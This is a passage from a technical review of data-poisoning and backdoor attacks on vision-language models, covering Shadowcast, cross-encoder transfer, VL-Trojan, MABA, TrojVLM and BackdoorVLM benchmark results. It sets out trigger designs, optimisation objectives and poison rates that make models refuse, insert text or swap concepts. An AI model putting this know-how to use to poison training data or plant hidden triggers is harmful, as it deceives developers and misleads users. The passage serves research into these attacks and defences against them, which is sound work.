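| Poisons | 5 to 200 (0.14% to 5.7%) | About 200 (1%) |
| What tuning changed | Small added LoRA matrices | All weights of the language model and connector |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
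| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 |
| Steps per poison image | 2,000, of 0.2/255 and later 0.1/255 | 1,000, of 1/255 |
| Extra clean examples of the original concept | None | Clean examples of cars |

Both experiments froze the vision encoder and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. The benchmark used about as many poisons as Xu and colleagues' largest runs, and its poison rate was slightly higher than the 0.9% that gave them over 60% success on the label tasks. Too few poisons or too low a poison rate is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

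The clean examples of cars look more important. The benchmark adds correctly labeled examples of the original concept so that a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. Shadowcast has no trigger, so training on ordinary pictures of cars with truthful captions directly counteracts the poison. The 20,000 other examples also draw on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which cars are common, whereas the 3,500 general image descriptions probably include few of Trump.

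The way the models were tuned may also have contributed. *BackdoorVLM* planted the same car-to-banana swap at a poison rate of 5%, with a visible patch as the trigger. The attack succeeded 64.8% of the time when the language model and connector were fully tuned, and 82.3% of the time when they were tuned with LoRA. If Shadowcast responds similarly, full tuning would weaken it but not eliminate it. Developers commonly use higher learning rates with LoRA than with full tuning, so the tenfold difference in learning rate is also less significant than it looks.

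The swap seems to be difficult for any attack. At the 1% poison rate, none of the benchmark's 12 data-level methods exceeded a 77.5% success rate on either model, though several reached 100% when the goal was a fixed refusal. The visible patch reached only 17.1% on LLaVA-1.5 at 1%, and passed 60% only with five times as many poisons. *BackdoorVLM* reran three of the image triggers at the higher rate but did not include Shadowcast.

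A weaker match between features is another possible cause. With steps of 1/255, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget in eight steps and can then move only in fairly coarse jumps, so the search may settle on a worse solution. A banana may also be harder to disguise as a car than one man as another. But differences between concepts do not always prevent feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues used to make an image classifier mistake fish for dogs.

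The variety of the photographs could also matter. In Liu and Zhang's rerun of Shadowcast, the attack worked well when all the imitated pictures showed golden retrievers and almost failed when they were random. Cars in everyday scenes vary in size, angle and surroundings, so their features may be more scattered than those of press photographs of one man. Separating these explanations would require testing a pair such as Trump and Biden in the benchmark's setup, or cars and bananas in the original one.

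### An independent measurement

An independent experiment closer to the original conditions gave Shadowcast a success rate of 97.17%. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for poisoned data, first running 19 attack configurations without a defense. For Shadowcast, they used the same collection of clean image descriptions as Xu and colleagues. When they removed all the poisons and trained again, the rate was 0.17%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but random variation is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

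They also tested weaker versions of the attack, with the same share of poisons but less alignment between the original and destination concepts. At 55% of the full alignment strength, the success rate was 55%, and at 20% strength it was only 10%. This suggests that Shadowcast depends on how well the poisons imitate the original concept, and that adding their captions to the data is not enough. It also shows how the benchmark's attack could have had little effect despite using plenty of poisons, if its banana images were a poor match for cars.

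Li and colleagues' result rules out the simplest explanation for the benchmark's zero, that Shadowcast works only for its inventors. Because they used the dataset on which the attack had already succeeded, the result doesn't show that it works on every pair of concepts or in a large and varied dataset.

### Choosing what to confuse

Xu and colleagues chose their concept pairs by hand and matched individual images at random. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *MP-Nav*, argue that random choices waste poisons. A large number of clean examples can dilute the poisons until the attack becomes weak or fails altogether. Their tool, a Multimodal Poison Navigator, makes two choices before the attacker alters any pixels:

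1. At the concept level, it looks for pairs that are already similar in meaning, so that the model has less to unlearn.
2. At the level of individual examples, it selects robust images to carry the poison instead of drawing them at random.

An existing attack then creates the poisons as usual. Zhang and colleagues report that the tool significantly improved both Shadowcast and another poisoning attack, AtoB, while preserving the models' ordinary performance. Li and colleagues describe the second choice as concentrating the poisons in one visual neighborhood, which fits the golden retriever result.

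MP-Nav doesn't improve on plain Shadowcast in every comparison. In Li and colleagues' tests without a defense, the attack reached 94.33% with MP-Nav and 97.17% without it. Both rates are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement, and the two attacks may not have been tested on the same concepts. MP-Nav would probably help more where plain Shadowcast is less effective, such as in a larger dataset with many clean examples of the original concept.

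Its first choice is also useful only to an attacker with a flexible goal. An attacker who wants the model to make any harmful mistake can search for the weakest pair, but one who wants to damage a particular politician or product can't switch to an easier target, though they can still choose the images carefully.

MP-Nav's preference for similar concepts lends some support to *BackdoorVLM*'s explanation for the zero it reports. The swaps that are easiest to plant may also be the hardest for users to notice. An error like calling a car a banana would be obvious. The plain-language summary of *MP-Nav* gives the example of a model that mistakes one medicine for another, which a patient might have no way of spotting.

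## Whether images poisoned for one model work on another

In most of Shadowcast's experiments, the attacker computes the poison images with the victim's own vision encoder. Someone who slips images into a public dataset usually can't know which models developers will tune on it. The poison could end up in the training data of:

- a different VLM that contains the same encoder
- a VLM with a different encoder
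- a later version of the same model, whose developer has trained the encoder further

### Why a perturbation can carry over

Suppose the attacker uses encoder A and the victim uses encoder B. Let $d_A(x)$ and $d_B(x)$ be the distances, in each encoder's features, between the poison image $x$ and the photograph of Trump that it imitates. The gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ show how each distance responds to changes in the pixels. The attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ that reduces $d_A$. In the victim's encoder, the distance then changes by approximately

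$$d_B(x-\eta g_A)-d_B(x)\;\approx\;-\eta\,g_A^\top g_B\;=\;-\eta\,\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in broadly similar directions, $\cos\theta$ is positive and the step also brings the poison closer to Trump in encoder B. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains transfer in these terms. It adds that some of the attacker's gradient may reflect peculiarities of the surrogate, the model that stands in for the victim, and that this part is unreliable elsewhere.

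The two encoders don't have to agree closely. In the earlier toy example, a perturbation of 8/255 shifted a single feature by about 106. If a second encoder has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first encoder's for only 55% of the pixel values, the other 45% push the feature the wrong way. That leaves a tenth of the effect, or about 10.6, which is still some 60 times the typical effect of random noise.

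Encoders trained on similar data for similar purposes probably respond to many of the same visual patterns. Miao and colleagues say their photo-protection method works on several models partly because many modern VLMs rely on CLIP-like features. However, they computed new perturbations for each model, so their "cross-model" results don't test whether perturbations made for one model work on another.

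### The same encoder in a different VLM

Two VLMs with the same frozen encoder compute the same features for a poison image. Their connectors may differ, but a connector can't easily undo a good match. If it is a single matrix $W$ and $\Delta z$ is the difference between two sets of features, then

$$\sigma_{\min}\|\Delta z\| \;\le\; \|\Delta z\,W\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|\Delta z\|.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Because of the upper bound, a small difference between the poison's features and Trump's stays fairly small after the connector. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the lower bound to show that the connector can't cancel a change in the features. They measured a $\sigma_{\min}$ of about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Strictly, the bounds apply to a linear connector like the first LLaVA's, but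 LLaVA-1.5's connector has two layers.

VEAttack alters images given to a finished model, not training data, but it shows how much these models depend on the image encoder. Mei and colleagues changed pixels by up to 4/255 to push CLIP's features away from their normal values. The caption score (CIDEr) fell from 115.5 to 7.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 79.7 to 3.7 for OpenFlamingo-9B, which combines CLIP with a different language model. Poisoning results also suggest that the encoder matters. When Liu and Zhang reran Shadowcast on golden retrievers, the attack succeeded almost equally often on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

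An attacker can no longer assume that most VLMs use CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the encoders of several open models. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 uses the variant EVA-CLIP. But Qwen2.5-VL has its own variable-resolution encoder, InternVL3 uses InternViT, and Kimi-VL uses MoonViT.

### Shadowcast's black-box test

Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker without access to the victim model by crafting poison images with two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and adding them to LLaVA-1.5's tuning data. All three models had about 7 billion parameters. The captions were based on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of the photographs, so making the poison did involve the victim model, though another VLM could probably have described the photographs just as well.

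The attack was weaker overall than when the images were made with the victim's own encoder, but Xu and colleagues judge that it "generally remains potent". For three of the tasks (Trump as Biden, the engine light as the fuel light, and video games as healthy activity), the success rate rose consistently with the poison rate, whichever model produced the images. For junk food as healthy food, it rose consistently with images from InstructBLIP but not with those from MiniGPT-v2. In the reverse direction, with images from LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 as the victim, the attack was also weaker but generally still worked.

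Xu and colleagues don't explain the junk-food exception. It may come from a difference in how they made the images. For InstructBLIP, they randomly resized and cropped each image during the search, because that model's training does the same. This discourages perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions, and may also help the images work on another encoder. They didn't do this for MiniGPT-v2, but that difference doesn't explain why the other three tasks still worked with MiniGPT-v2.

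The source encoders differed from the victim's but were related to it. InstructBLIP inherits EVA-CLIP from BLIP-2, and MiniGPT-v2 also uses an encoder from the EVA family. EVA's developers first trained it to reproduce the features of CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The gradients of these encoders may therefore agree more than those of two unrelated networks. The test supports transfer between related encoders, but it is weaker evidence for transfer to an encoder like MoonViT.

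### Preference poisoning across newer models

More recent evidence comes from Jian and Yang (October 2026), who crafted images on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to train three other models. As a control, they also trained each of the three on the same examples with unaltered images. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the perturbations.

| False answer | Qwen3-VL-2B (source) | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-1B |
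|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 0.0% → 79.8% | 0.0% → 16.0% | 0.5% → 12.5% | 0.5% → 20.5% |
| Red car is blue | 0.5% → 66.5% | 0.5% → 15.0% | 0.0% → 18.5% | 0.0% → 15.5% |
| Red traffic light is green | 1.0% → 98.0% | 0.0% → 42.0% | 0.0% → 41.0% | 0.5% → 59.0% |

The perturbations affected every victim, with gains of 12 to 58.5 percentage points, but much less than they affected the source. With access to Qwen3-VL-8B, an attacker could craft images that made it call red cars blue 86% of the time, compared with 15% for transferred images. Belonging to the same model family as the source didn't clearly make a victim more vulnerable, since Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B had similar results.

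The InternVL figures for Trump may understate the change, because these models often refuse to identify people, and a refusal can't contain the attacker's answer even if the poison has shifted the model's associations. Before the training, InternVL3.5-8B did not name Biden in any of the test photographs of him.

These results concern preference training (DPO), not instruction tuning, and the attack used gradient alignment. Shadowcast's method, feature collision, barely worked in this setting even with the victim's own encoder. The table therefore shows that some poisoned images transfer between modern VLMs with different encoders, but not that Shadowcast's images would.

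### Encoders with little in common

Mei and colleagues also found cases where transfer almost completely failed. They crafted images with the encoders of two VLMs, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, using a budget of 16/255, twice Shadowcast's. The images badly damaged the captions of the model they were made for, lowering scores to 9.1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 19.3 for Qwen-VL. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same images gave scores of 114.5 and 119.4, close to the normal 115.5. Images made for either mPLUG-Owl2 or Qwen-VL also had little effect on the other model.

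Attacks made using CLIP had less uniform results. The next table gives caption scores for several victim models, where a lower score means a more successful attack. FARE is a version of CLIP with further training to keep its features stable when images are perturbed. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others.

| Encoder used for crafting | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
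|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images crafted on CLIP cut the score of MiniGPT-4, which uses the same encoder as BLIP-2, by 43%, but cut the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only about 5%. Shadowcast's black-box test also depended on transfer between CLIP and the EVA family, so it may have been a favorable case.

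To explain the failures, Mei and colleagues plotted features from the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL in two dimensions. Each encoder's features formed a separate cluster. Mei and colleagues suggest that each encoder became specialized through training with its own VLM, so a perturbation that matters in one feature space is irrelevant in another.

The failed attacks are better evidence for this than the map is, because separate clusters show only that two encoders represent images with different numbers, not that their gradients differ. If someone copied CLIP and rearranged the order of its 1,024 output numbers, the copy's features would probably form a separate cluster, yet every perturbation made for CLIP would affect the copy in exactly the same way.

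The failures still look discouraging for an attacker, because VEAttack has an easier goal than Shadowcast. It succeeds if an image's features move far from their normal values in any direction, whereas a poison's features have to approach those of a particular concept. But Mei and colleagues measured whether one altered image ruins one caption. In training, small effects can add up over hundreds of poisons, which may partly explain why Jian and Yang's images transferred.

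### After the encoder has changed

The FARE column also shows that the attack can fail when the attacker has an older version of the victim's encoder. Images crafted on the original CLIP reduced LLaVA-1.5's score almost to zero, but had practically no effect when FARE replaced CLIP as the encoder. The result was the same with TeCoA, another version of CLIP with similar training.

These versions are an extreme case, since their developers trained them specifically to resist perturbations. Ordinary training on captions and questions may leave more of the attack intact. Qwen-VL's encoder began as a large CLIP-type network before further training, and attacks crafted on CLIP hardly affected it. But it also differs from CLIP ViT-L/14 in size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that training. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would craft poisons on a public encoder, train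 the encoder further in the usual way, and only then tune a VLM on the poisons.

Transfer worked better in the opposite direction. Images crafted on FARE reduced LLaVA-1.5's score with the original CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7, and did more damage than images crafted on CLIP to all three models with other encoders. According to Mei and colleagues, small superficial changes don't work on a robust encoder, so the search has to find larger changes in meaning that also affect other encoders. A poisoner might therefore get better transfer by downloading a robust version of CLIP and crafting the images on that, but Mei and colleagues tested these images only on finished models.

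### Crafting for several encoders at once

An attacker who can't identify the victim's encoder can try to match features in several. For $K$ encoders $F_1,\dots,F_K$, Shadowcast's formula would become

$$\min_{x_p}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\|F_k(x_p)-F_k(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $w_k$ sets the importance of each encoder. Pixel changes that help with only one of them now count for less. The drawback is that a single perturbation has to serve every encoder within the same budget, so the match in each will probably be worse.

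The recent evidence again comes from attacks on models that were already trained. *JECA^2* (2026) targeted VLMs that judge whether an image has been manipulated. Images crafted on one such model, SIDA, fooled another, FakeShield, 38.5% of the time. Crafting images on both models raised this to only 45.2%, even though the attacker then had access to FakeShield. Because of that access, the second figure doesn't measure transfer to an unknown model.

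Which encoders an attack uses probably matters more than how many. Mei and colleagues note that recent black-box attacks often combine several general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, and they think the poor transfer from specialized encoders supports this practice.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who knows the encoder, and can count on the developer to keep it frozen, does not need to know the language model, the connector or the rest of the training data. If the attacker knows only that the encoder is related to CLIP, an open VLM can serve as a substitute, but the attack will succeed less often or need more poisoned images. The outcome is hard to predict when the encoder is unrelated or heavily retrained. Jian and Yang's images kept part of their effect under preference training, while VEAttack's images had almost no effect in several cases.

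All the victims in these poisoning tests were open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Tests on commercial models have used images altered at the time of use. *JECA^2* reports that its images fooled closed general-purpose VLMs in 11.9–18.2% of cases, against 2.7% for random noise. *Grounding-Driven Attack* also includes GPT-5.4 among its targets. These results suggest that commercial encoders share some weaknesses with open ones, but they are not evidence that a commercial model would learn a false association from a few hundred poisoned examples. Researchers could test this through a service that tunes a proprietary model on customers' images, though the result would apply to that service's tuning method, not to the provider's much larger training runs.

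Attackers can also avoid the problem with a visible trigger, which doesn't have to match any particular encoder's features. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025) found that backdoors generalize better when the trigger pattern does not depend on a specific model architecture.

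## Backdoors opened by an image pattern or a phrase

A backdoor with a visible trigger takes far less work to create than a Shadowcast poison because it requires no gradients and no knowledge of the victim's encoder. The attacker starts with an ordinary training example, adds the trigger to the image, the instruction or both, and replaces the response, which usually makes the example a dirty-label poison. For example, a photograph might show a bird, with an instruction asking what color its belly is and the response "brown". To plant a targeted refusal, the attacker pastes a small square of noise onto the photograph and changes the response to a fixed sentence declining to help.

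### Why the model learns the trigger

During tuning, the model has to fit the poisoned examples along with the clean ones. Suppose it could not detect the trigger at all. A share $\rho$ of the examples would call for a refusal and the rest for an ordinary answer, with nothing to tell them apart. If the model starts a refusal with probability $p$, its average loss on that choice is

$$-\rho\log p-(1-\rho)\log(1-p),$$

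which is lowest at $p=\rho$. At a poison rate of 1%, the model would give a refusal a probability of 1%. A model that always picks the most probable next word would then never refuse, and the attack success rate (ASR) would be zero.

If the model can detect the trigger, it can bring the loss close to zero by refusing when the trigger is present and answering normally otherwise. The trigger is an easy shortcut because it is the only thing that all the poisoned examples share and the clean examples lack. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) found a similar effect when it added artificial shortcuts to image–text pairs: CLIP came to rely on them and suppressed features it had learned before. However, that experiment trained CLIP to match images with captions, not to follow instructions.

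How well a trigger works therefore depends largely on how clearly it shows up in the numbers that the trainable parts of the model receive. *BackdoorVLM* uses these basic types:

- **Patch (BadNets-I):** a 30 × 30 square of random noise at a random position. It would cover about 0.8% of a 336 × 336 image.
- **Blend (Blended):** a picture of Hello Kitty mixed into the whole photograph at 20% strength. A pixel value of 200 under a Hello Kitty value of 50 becomes 170, a much larger change than Shadowcast's limit of 8.
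- **Wave (SIG):** a regular pattern of stripes added to the whole image.
- **Word or sentence (BadNets-T and AddSent):** the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random place in the instruction, or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." at its end.
- **Word and patch together (BadNets-MM):** "BadMagic" in the instruction and the noise square in the image.

### VL-Trojan: a patch designed for a frozen encoder

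A frozen encoder can make a plain patch hard for the model to detect. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, studied this in OpenFlamingo, a VLM in which the CLIP encoder and the language model are frozen and only the layers connecting them are trained. They found that the features of patched photographs overlapped heavily with those of clean ones, so the model had to learn different answers for nearly identical inputs. When the encoder was trainable, the features of the patched images formed a separate cluster.

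VL-Trojan searches for a patch that produces such a cluster without any change to the encoder. In simplified form, it minimizes the average of

$$\alpha\left[\cos\big(F(\hat x),F(x)\big)+\cos\big(F(\hat x),G(y)\big)\right]-\beta\cos\big(F(\hat x),F(\hat x')\big).$$

$F$ and $G$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ is a clean image, $y$ is its correct text, and $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$ are two different images with the patch. The terms weighted by $\alpha$ push a patched image's features away from those of its clean version and its correct description. The term weighted by $\beta$ pulls the features of patched images together. VL-Trojan thus puts its poisons in a region of feature space that no ordinary image occupies, whereas Shadowcast hides a poison among the features of an existing concept.

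The attack also has a text trigger, which it builds one character at a time. At each step, the search tries every permitted character and keeps the few strings that make the encoded instruction least similar to the original. The resulting triggers tend to be meaningless, such as "zbw", which *BackdoorVLM* got when it reran the method.

Liang and colleagues added 116 poisons, or 0.5%, to a set of image descriptions. The poisoned responses said that the image showed a banana. On ordinary COCO photographs with the triggers, the tuned model mentioned a banana 99.8% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a plain patch and 30.7% for a blend. With only 23 poisons, VL-Trojan still exceeded 80%. A test at 0.25%, or about 58 poisons, shows which components matter:

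| Trigger | ASR on COCO |
|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.7% |
| Patch pushed away from clean features | 89.0% |
| Patch that only clusters the poisoned images | 16.6% |
| Patch optimized for both | 96.7% |
| Optimized text alone | 1.0% |
| Optimized patch and text | 97.9% |

Most of the success comes from pushing the features away from those of clean images. This fits the loss argument, because a tight cluster helps little if clean images occupy the same region.

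However, the patch depends on the attacker knowing the encoder. When Liang and colleagues optimized it on other versions of CLIP, the image trigger alone succeeded 1.1%, 0.7% and 64.6% of the time. Adding the text trigger raised all three figures above 97%. The text trigger had failed with 58 poisons, but these runs used 116, so it probably accounted for most of the success. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder may therefore do better with a strange string of letters than with an optimized patch.

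### MABA: triggers for a different kind of image

An attacker may build poisons from one kind of picture while the model's users upload another. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift* tested this mismatch. It used an image generator to restyle the tuning images as expressionist or realist pictures, tuned OpenFlamingo on them with 5% of the data poisoned, and tried the triggers on ordinary photographs.

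After tuning on the expressionist set, the plain patch succeeded on only 7.7% of COCO photographs, while the blend succeeded on 99.2%. After tuning on the realist set, the rates were 14.3% and 98.4%. The patch kept a high success rate when ordinary images made up just 10% of the tuning data, so the patch itself was not too weak. The model had apparently learned the patch together with the style around it, and that share of ordinary images was enough to separate the two. The patch may fail much less often after tuning on a large public mixture, where styles already vary.

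The same work proposes the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA). Its image trigger is a yellow oval, blended in at 50% strength. The attacker places the oval over the regions that an attribution method identifies as most important for the correct answer, rather than in a fixed corner, so it covers some of the evidence that would compete with it. A two-part version, MABA*, also puts unusual symbols such as curly brackets around key words in the instruction.

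To measure how well a trigger carries over, the experiments use a score that amounts to

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left(\frac{\text{ASR on the user's data}}{\text{ASR on the attacker's data}},\,1\right).$$

The published formula has a sign reversed, but the reported scores fit this version. The printed scores for three models and two styles average 0.27 for the plain patch and 0.61 for MABA, although the paper gives these averages as 0.32 and 0.68. The improvement comes from OpenFlamingo and Otter, where MABA scored between 0.77 and 0.82. On BLIP-2 it scored 0.21 and 0.26. The ordinary blend scored at least 0.98 in every case, so MABA's advantage over the blend is that MABA leaves most of the picture unchanged.

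A larger experiment used 350,000 varied examples. At a poison rate of 0.2%, or about 700 examples, MABA succeeded about 97% of the time. The plain patch and the blend also worked at that poison rate, which suggests that MABA's careful placement matters less when the tuning data is large and varied.

### TrojVLM: unwanted text inside a correct caption

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which someone who controls training tries to make the model insert chosen text into otherwise accurate captions. The trigger is a 20 × 20 patch, and the inserted text is a word, a sentence or a web address. The poisoned captions contain this text at random positions.

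Ordinary training on these captions can damage the model's language, because a web address in the middle of a sentence breaks the usual connections between words. Lyu and colleagues saw outputs that repeated the inserted text or contained nonsense such as "eating a spoon". They therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\bar e_i,e_i).$$

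$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss. For each of the $N$ tokens in the response, $e_i$ is the vector for the correct token and $\bar e_i$ is the vector for the model's prediction. The new term gives partial credit for a prediction close in meaning to the correct word, whereas the usual loss depends only on the probability of that exact word.

The researchers trained only BLIP-2's connector and kept the encoder and language model frozen. The inserted text appeared for 97.5% to 99.7% of triggered images, depending on the task and text. On Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, the captions scored 114.3 on CIDEr with the inserted sentence removed, about the same as the clean model's 113.5. A plain patch attack had the same success rate, but its captions scored only 101.5.

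TrojVLM's special loss mainly improves the quality of the captions. Without it, the attack's success rate on Flickr8k was still between 96% and 98%, but the caption score fell by 2 to 6 points. An attacker who can only add data could therefore probably get most of the effect. The default poison rate was 10%, or several hundred poisoned examples on Flickr8k, and the success rate was still 97.3% at 5%. Patch size made more difference, with a success rate of 66% for a 5 × 5 patch, 83% for 10 × 10, and 98% for the default size.

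Lyu and colleagues also tested how much of the image the backdoor needs. They kept only the roughly 1% of image tokens that contained the patch and set the rest to zero. The model still produced the attacker's sentence, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt and black pants. With every token set to zero, it produced only the generic description. The rest of the photograph thus seems to contribute almost nothing to the link between the patch and the attacker's text.

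VLOOD, a related training-level attack, does not need the victim's original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it works with data from a different distribution.

### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

These experiments used different models, goals and numbers of poisons, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM* ran 12 data-level attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same 20,000 clean examples. Its main comparison added about 200 poisons (roughly 1%) and tuned the language model and connector for two passes with the encoder frozen.

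A refusal attack succeeds if the model's answer matches the attacker's sentence exactly, and an injection attack succeeds if the answer ends with a fixed phrase. Concept substitution succeeds if the model calls a car a banana, and perceptual hijack succeeds if it describes the *Mona Lisa* whatever the picture shows. The table gives the success rate with the trigger present, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

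| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| One sentence | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Wave | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Blend | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
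| Word and patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |
| VL-Trojan | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 68.3 / 55.9 | 98.6 / 98.1 |
| MABA* | 100.0 / 99.8 | 99.1 / 99.9 | 62.5 / 50.1 | 99.1 / 96.2 |

Every attack with a text component succeeded at least 96% of the time for every goal except concept substitution. The backdoors almost never opened without a trigger. The jailbreak results, which are not in the table, follow a similar pattern.

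LLaVA's small drop on VQAv2 seems to come from the extra tuning rather than the backdoor, since the model scored 75.2 with a word trigger that always worked and 75.3 with a patch that never did.

A patch can still backdoor LLaVA despite the 0% results. With about 1,000 poisons, or 5%, the patch caused a refusal 99.3% of the time. Longer training on the original 200 poisons also raised the patch's success rate for refusals and injections, so a model that scores 0% may develop a working backdoor after only a few more passes over the data.

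The number of poisons may matter more than the rate. A patch worked with about 700 poisons at a rate of 0.2% in the domain-shift experiments on OpenFlamingo, but failed with 200 at 1% on LLaVA. The models and training differ, so this is only suggestive. Researchers who use small tuning sets still tend to choose high rates. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) poisons 300 of 3,000 examples (10%) by default and uses higher rates where an attack is weak.

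The blend probably does better than the patch because it changes the whole image and so affects every part of the encoder's output. *BackdoorVLM* adds that the model can respond after detecting only part of the pattern. The benchmark doesn't explain why the blend was so much weaker on Qwen. Qwen's different encoder is one possible reason, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that.

For every trigger that includes text, concept substitution had the lowest success rate of the four goals. A refusal is the same string every time, so each poisoned example reinforces the same few tokens. To replace "car" with "banana", the model has to find the right place in a new sentence and keep the rest fluent. The clean examples of cars also work against the swap, as they probably did with Shadowcast. The patch and the wave scored higher on concept substitution than on the other goals, partly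 because the poisoned models sometimes called cars bananas even without a trigger. LLaVA did so on 17.1% of inputs with the patch and 11.2% without it, so the trigger added about 6 percentage points.

Small differences between attacks may not be meaningful. For the 5% patch on LLaVA, *BackdoorVLM* reports a concept-substitution rate of 64.8% in one comparison and 71.7% in another, apparently with the same setup.

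### When text and image triggers compete

An attacker might use a two-part trigger, hoping that the backdoor opens only when both parts are present and so is less likely to open by accident. In *BackdoorVLM*, most of these backdoors opened with the text alone. After training with a word and a patch together, LLaVA refused 100% of the time when given only the word and 0% when given only the patch. VL-Trojan and MABA* gave the same result for refusals.

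The way the model receives text probably explains much of this. A trigger word always becomes the same token vectors, which go straight to the language model, while the patch has to pass through an encoder and may barely change its output. Once the model has learned the word, its loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the patch. Training for five passes instead of two did not change the result.

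VL-Trojan's optimized patch succeeded 99.9% of the time in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where it was the only trigger, but 0% of the time in the benchmark, where the model had learned it alongside a text trigger. The models differed, but the presence of the text trigger, an easier cue, is enough to explain the gap.

*BackdoorVLM* then tried to force the models to use both the text trigger and the image trigger. For every poisoned example, it added one example with only the text trigger and one with only the image trigger, both with normal responses. The table shows the refusal rates on LLaVA.

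| Two-part trigger | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and plain patch | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| MABA* | 80.0% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| VL-Trojan | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |

With a plain patch, LLaVA responded to the word alone almost the same way as to the word and patch together. VL-Trojan's patch is distinct enough in feature space for the model to separate the two cases. A backdoor that requires both the word and the patch is therefore possible, but it takes a well-designed patch and extra training examples. Qwen learned the distinction better even with the plain patch, refusing 9.8% of the time with the word alone and 93.6% with both.

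When the attack's goal is more visual, the image trigger also has some effect. With MABA*, LLaVA substituted a banana for a car 47.7% of the time with only the text trigger, 8.3% with only the image trigger, and 62.5% with both.

Text triggers also dominate in other kinds of model. In robot models, *AttackVLA* (2025) measured average success rates of 66.7% for a text trigger, 46.2% for a visual one and 58.4% for both together. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found that in image generators, an image trigger added no successes beyond those of the text trigger.

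But text triggers are not always more effective than image triggers. In Liang and colleagues' test with 58 poisons, the text trigger was nearly useless, while the optimized patch succeeded 96.7% of the time. OpenFlamingo's language model was frozen in that test, so only the connecting layers could learn to respond to the string, whereas the benchmark tuned the language model. The choice of characters also matters. In the domain-shift experiments on OpenFlamingo, a six-character trigger of rare symbols succeeded more than 99% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5%, while an ordinary six-character word succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

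A text backdoor can also endanger users who never type the trigger. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors using text alone, then searched for small image changes that would open them. Because a VLM turns image patches and words into vectors of the same length, an attacker can try to make an image's vectors resemble those of the trigger word. The search requires full access to the model's parameters. The researchers tried 100 photographs on each of eight poisoned models and found working changes for 48 to 100 photographs in three models, for only 4 in two others, and for none in the remaining three.

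### Which parts of the model can hold a backdoor

*BackdoorVLM* tested whether tuning only part of LLaVA limits the damage, planting the noise patch at a 5% poison rate and varying which parameters could change.

| Parts tuned | Refusal | Injection | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
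| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100.0% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

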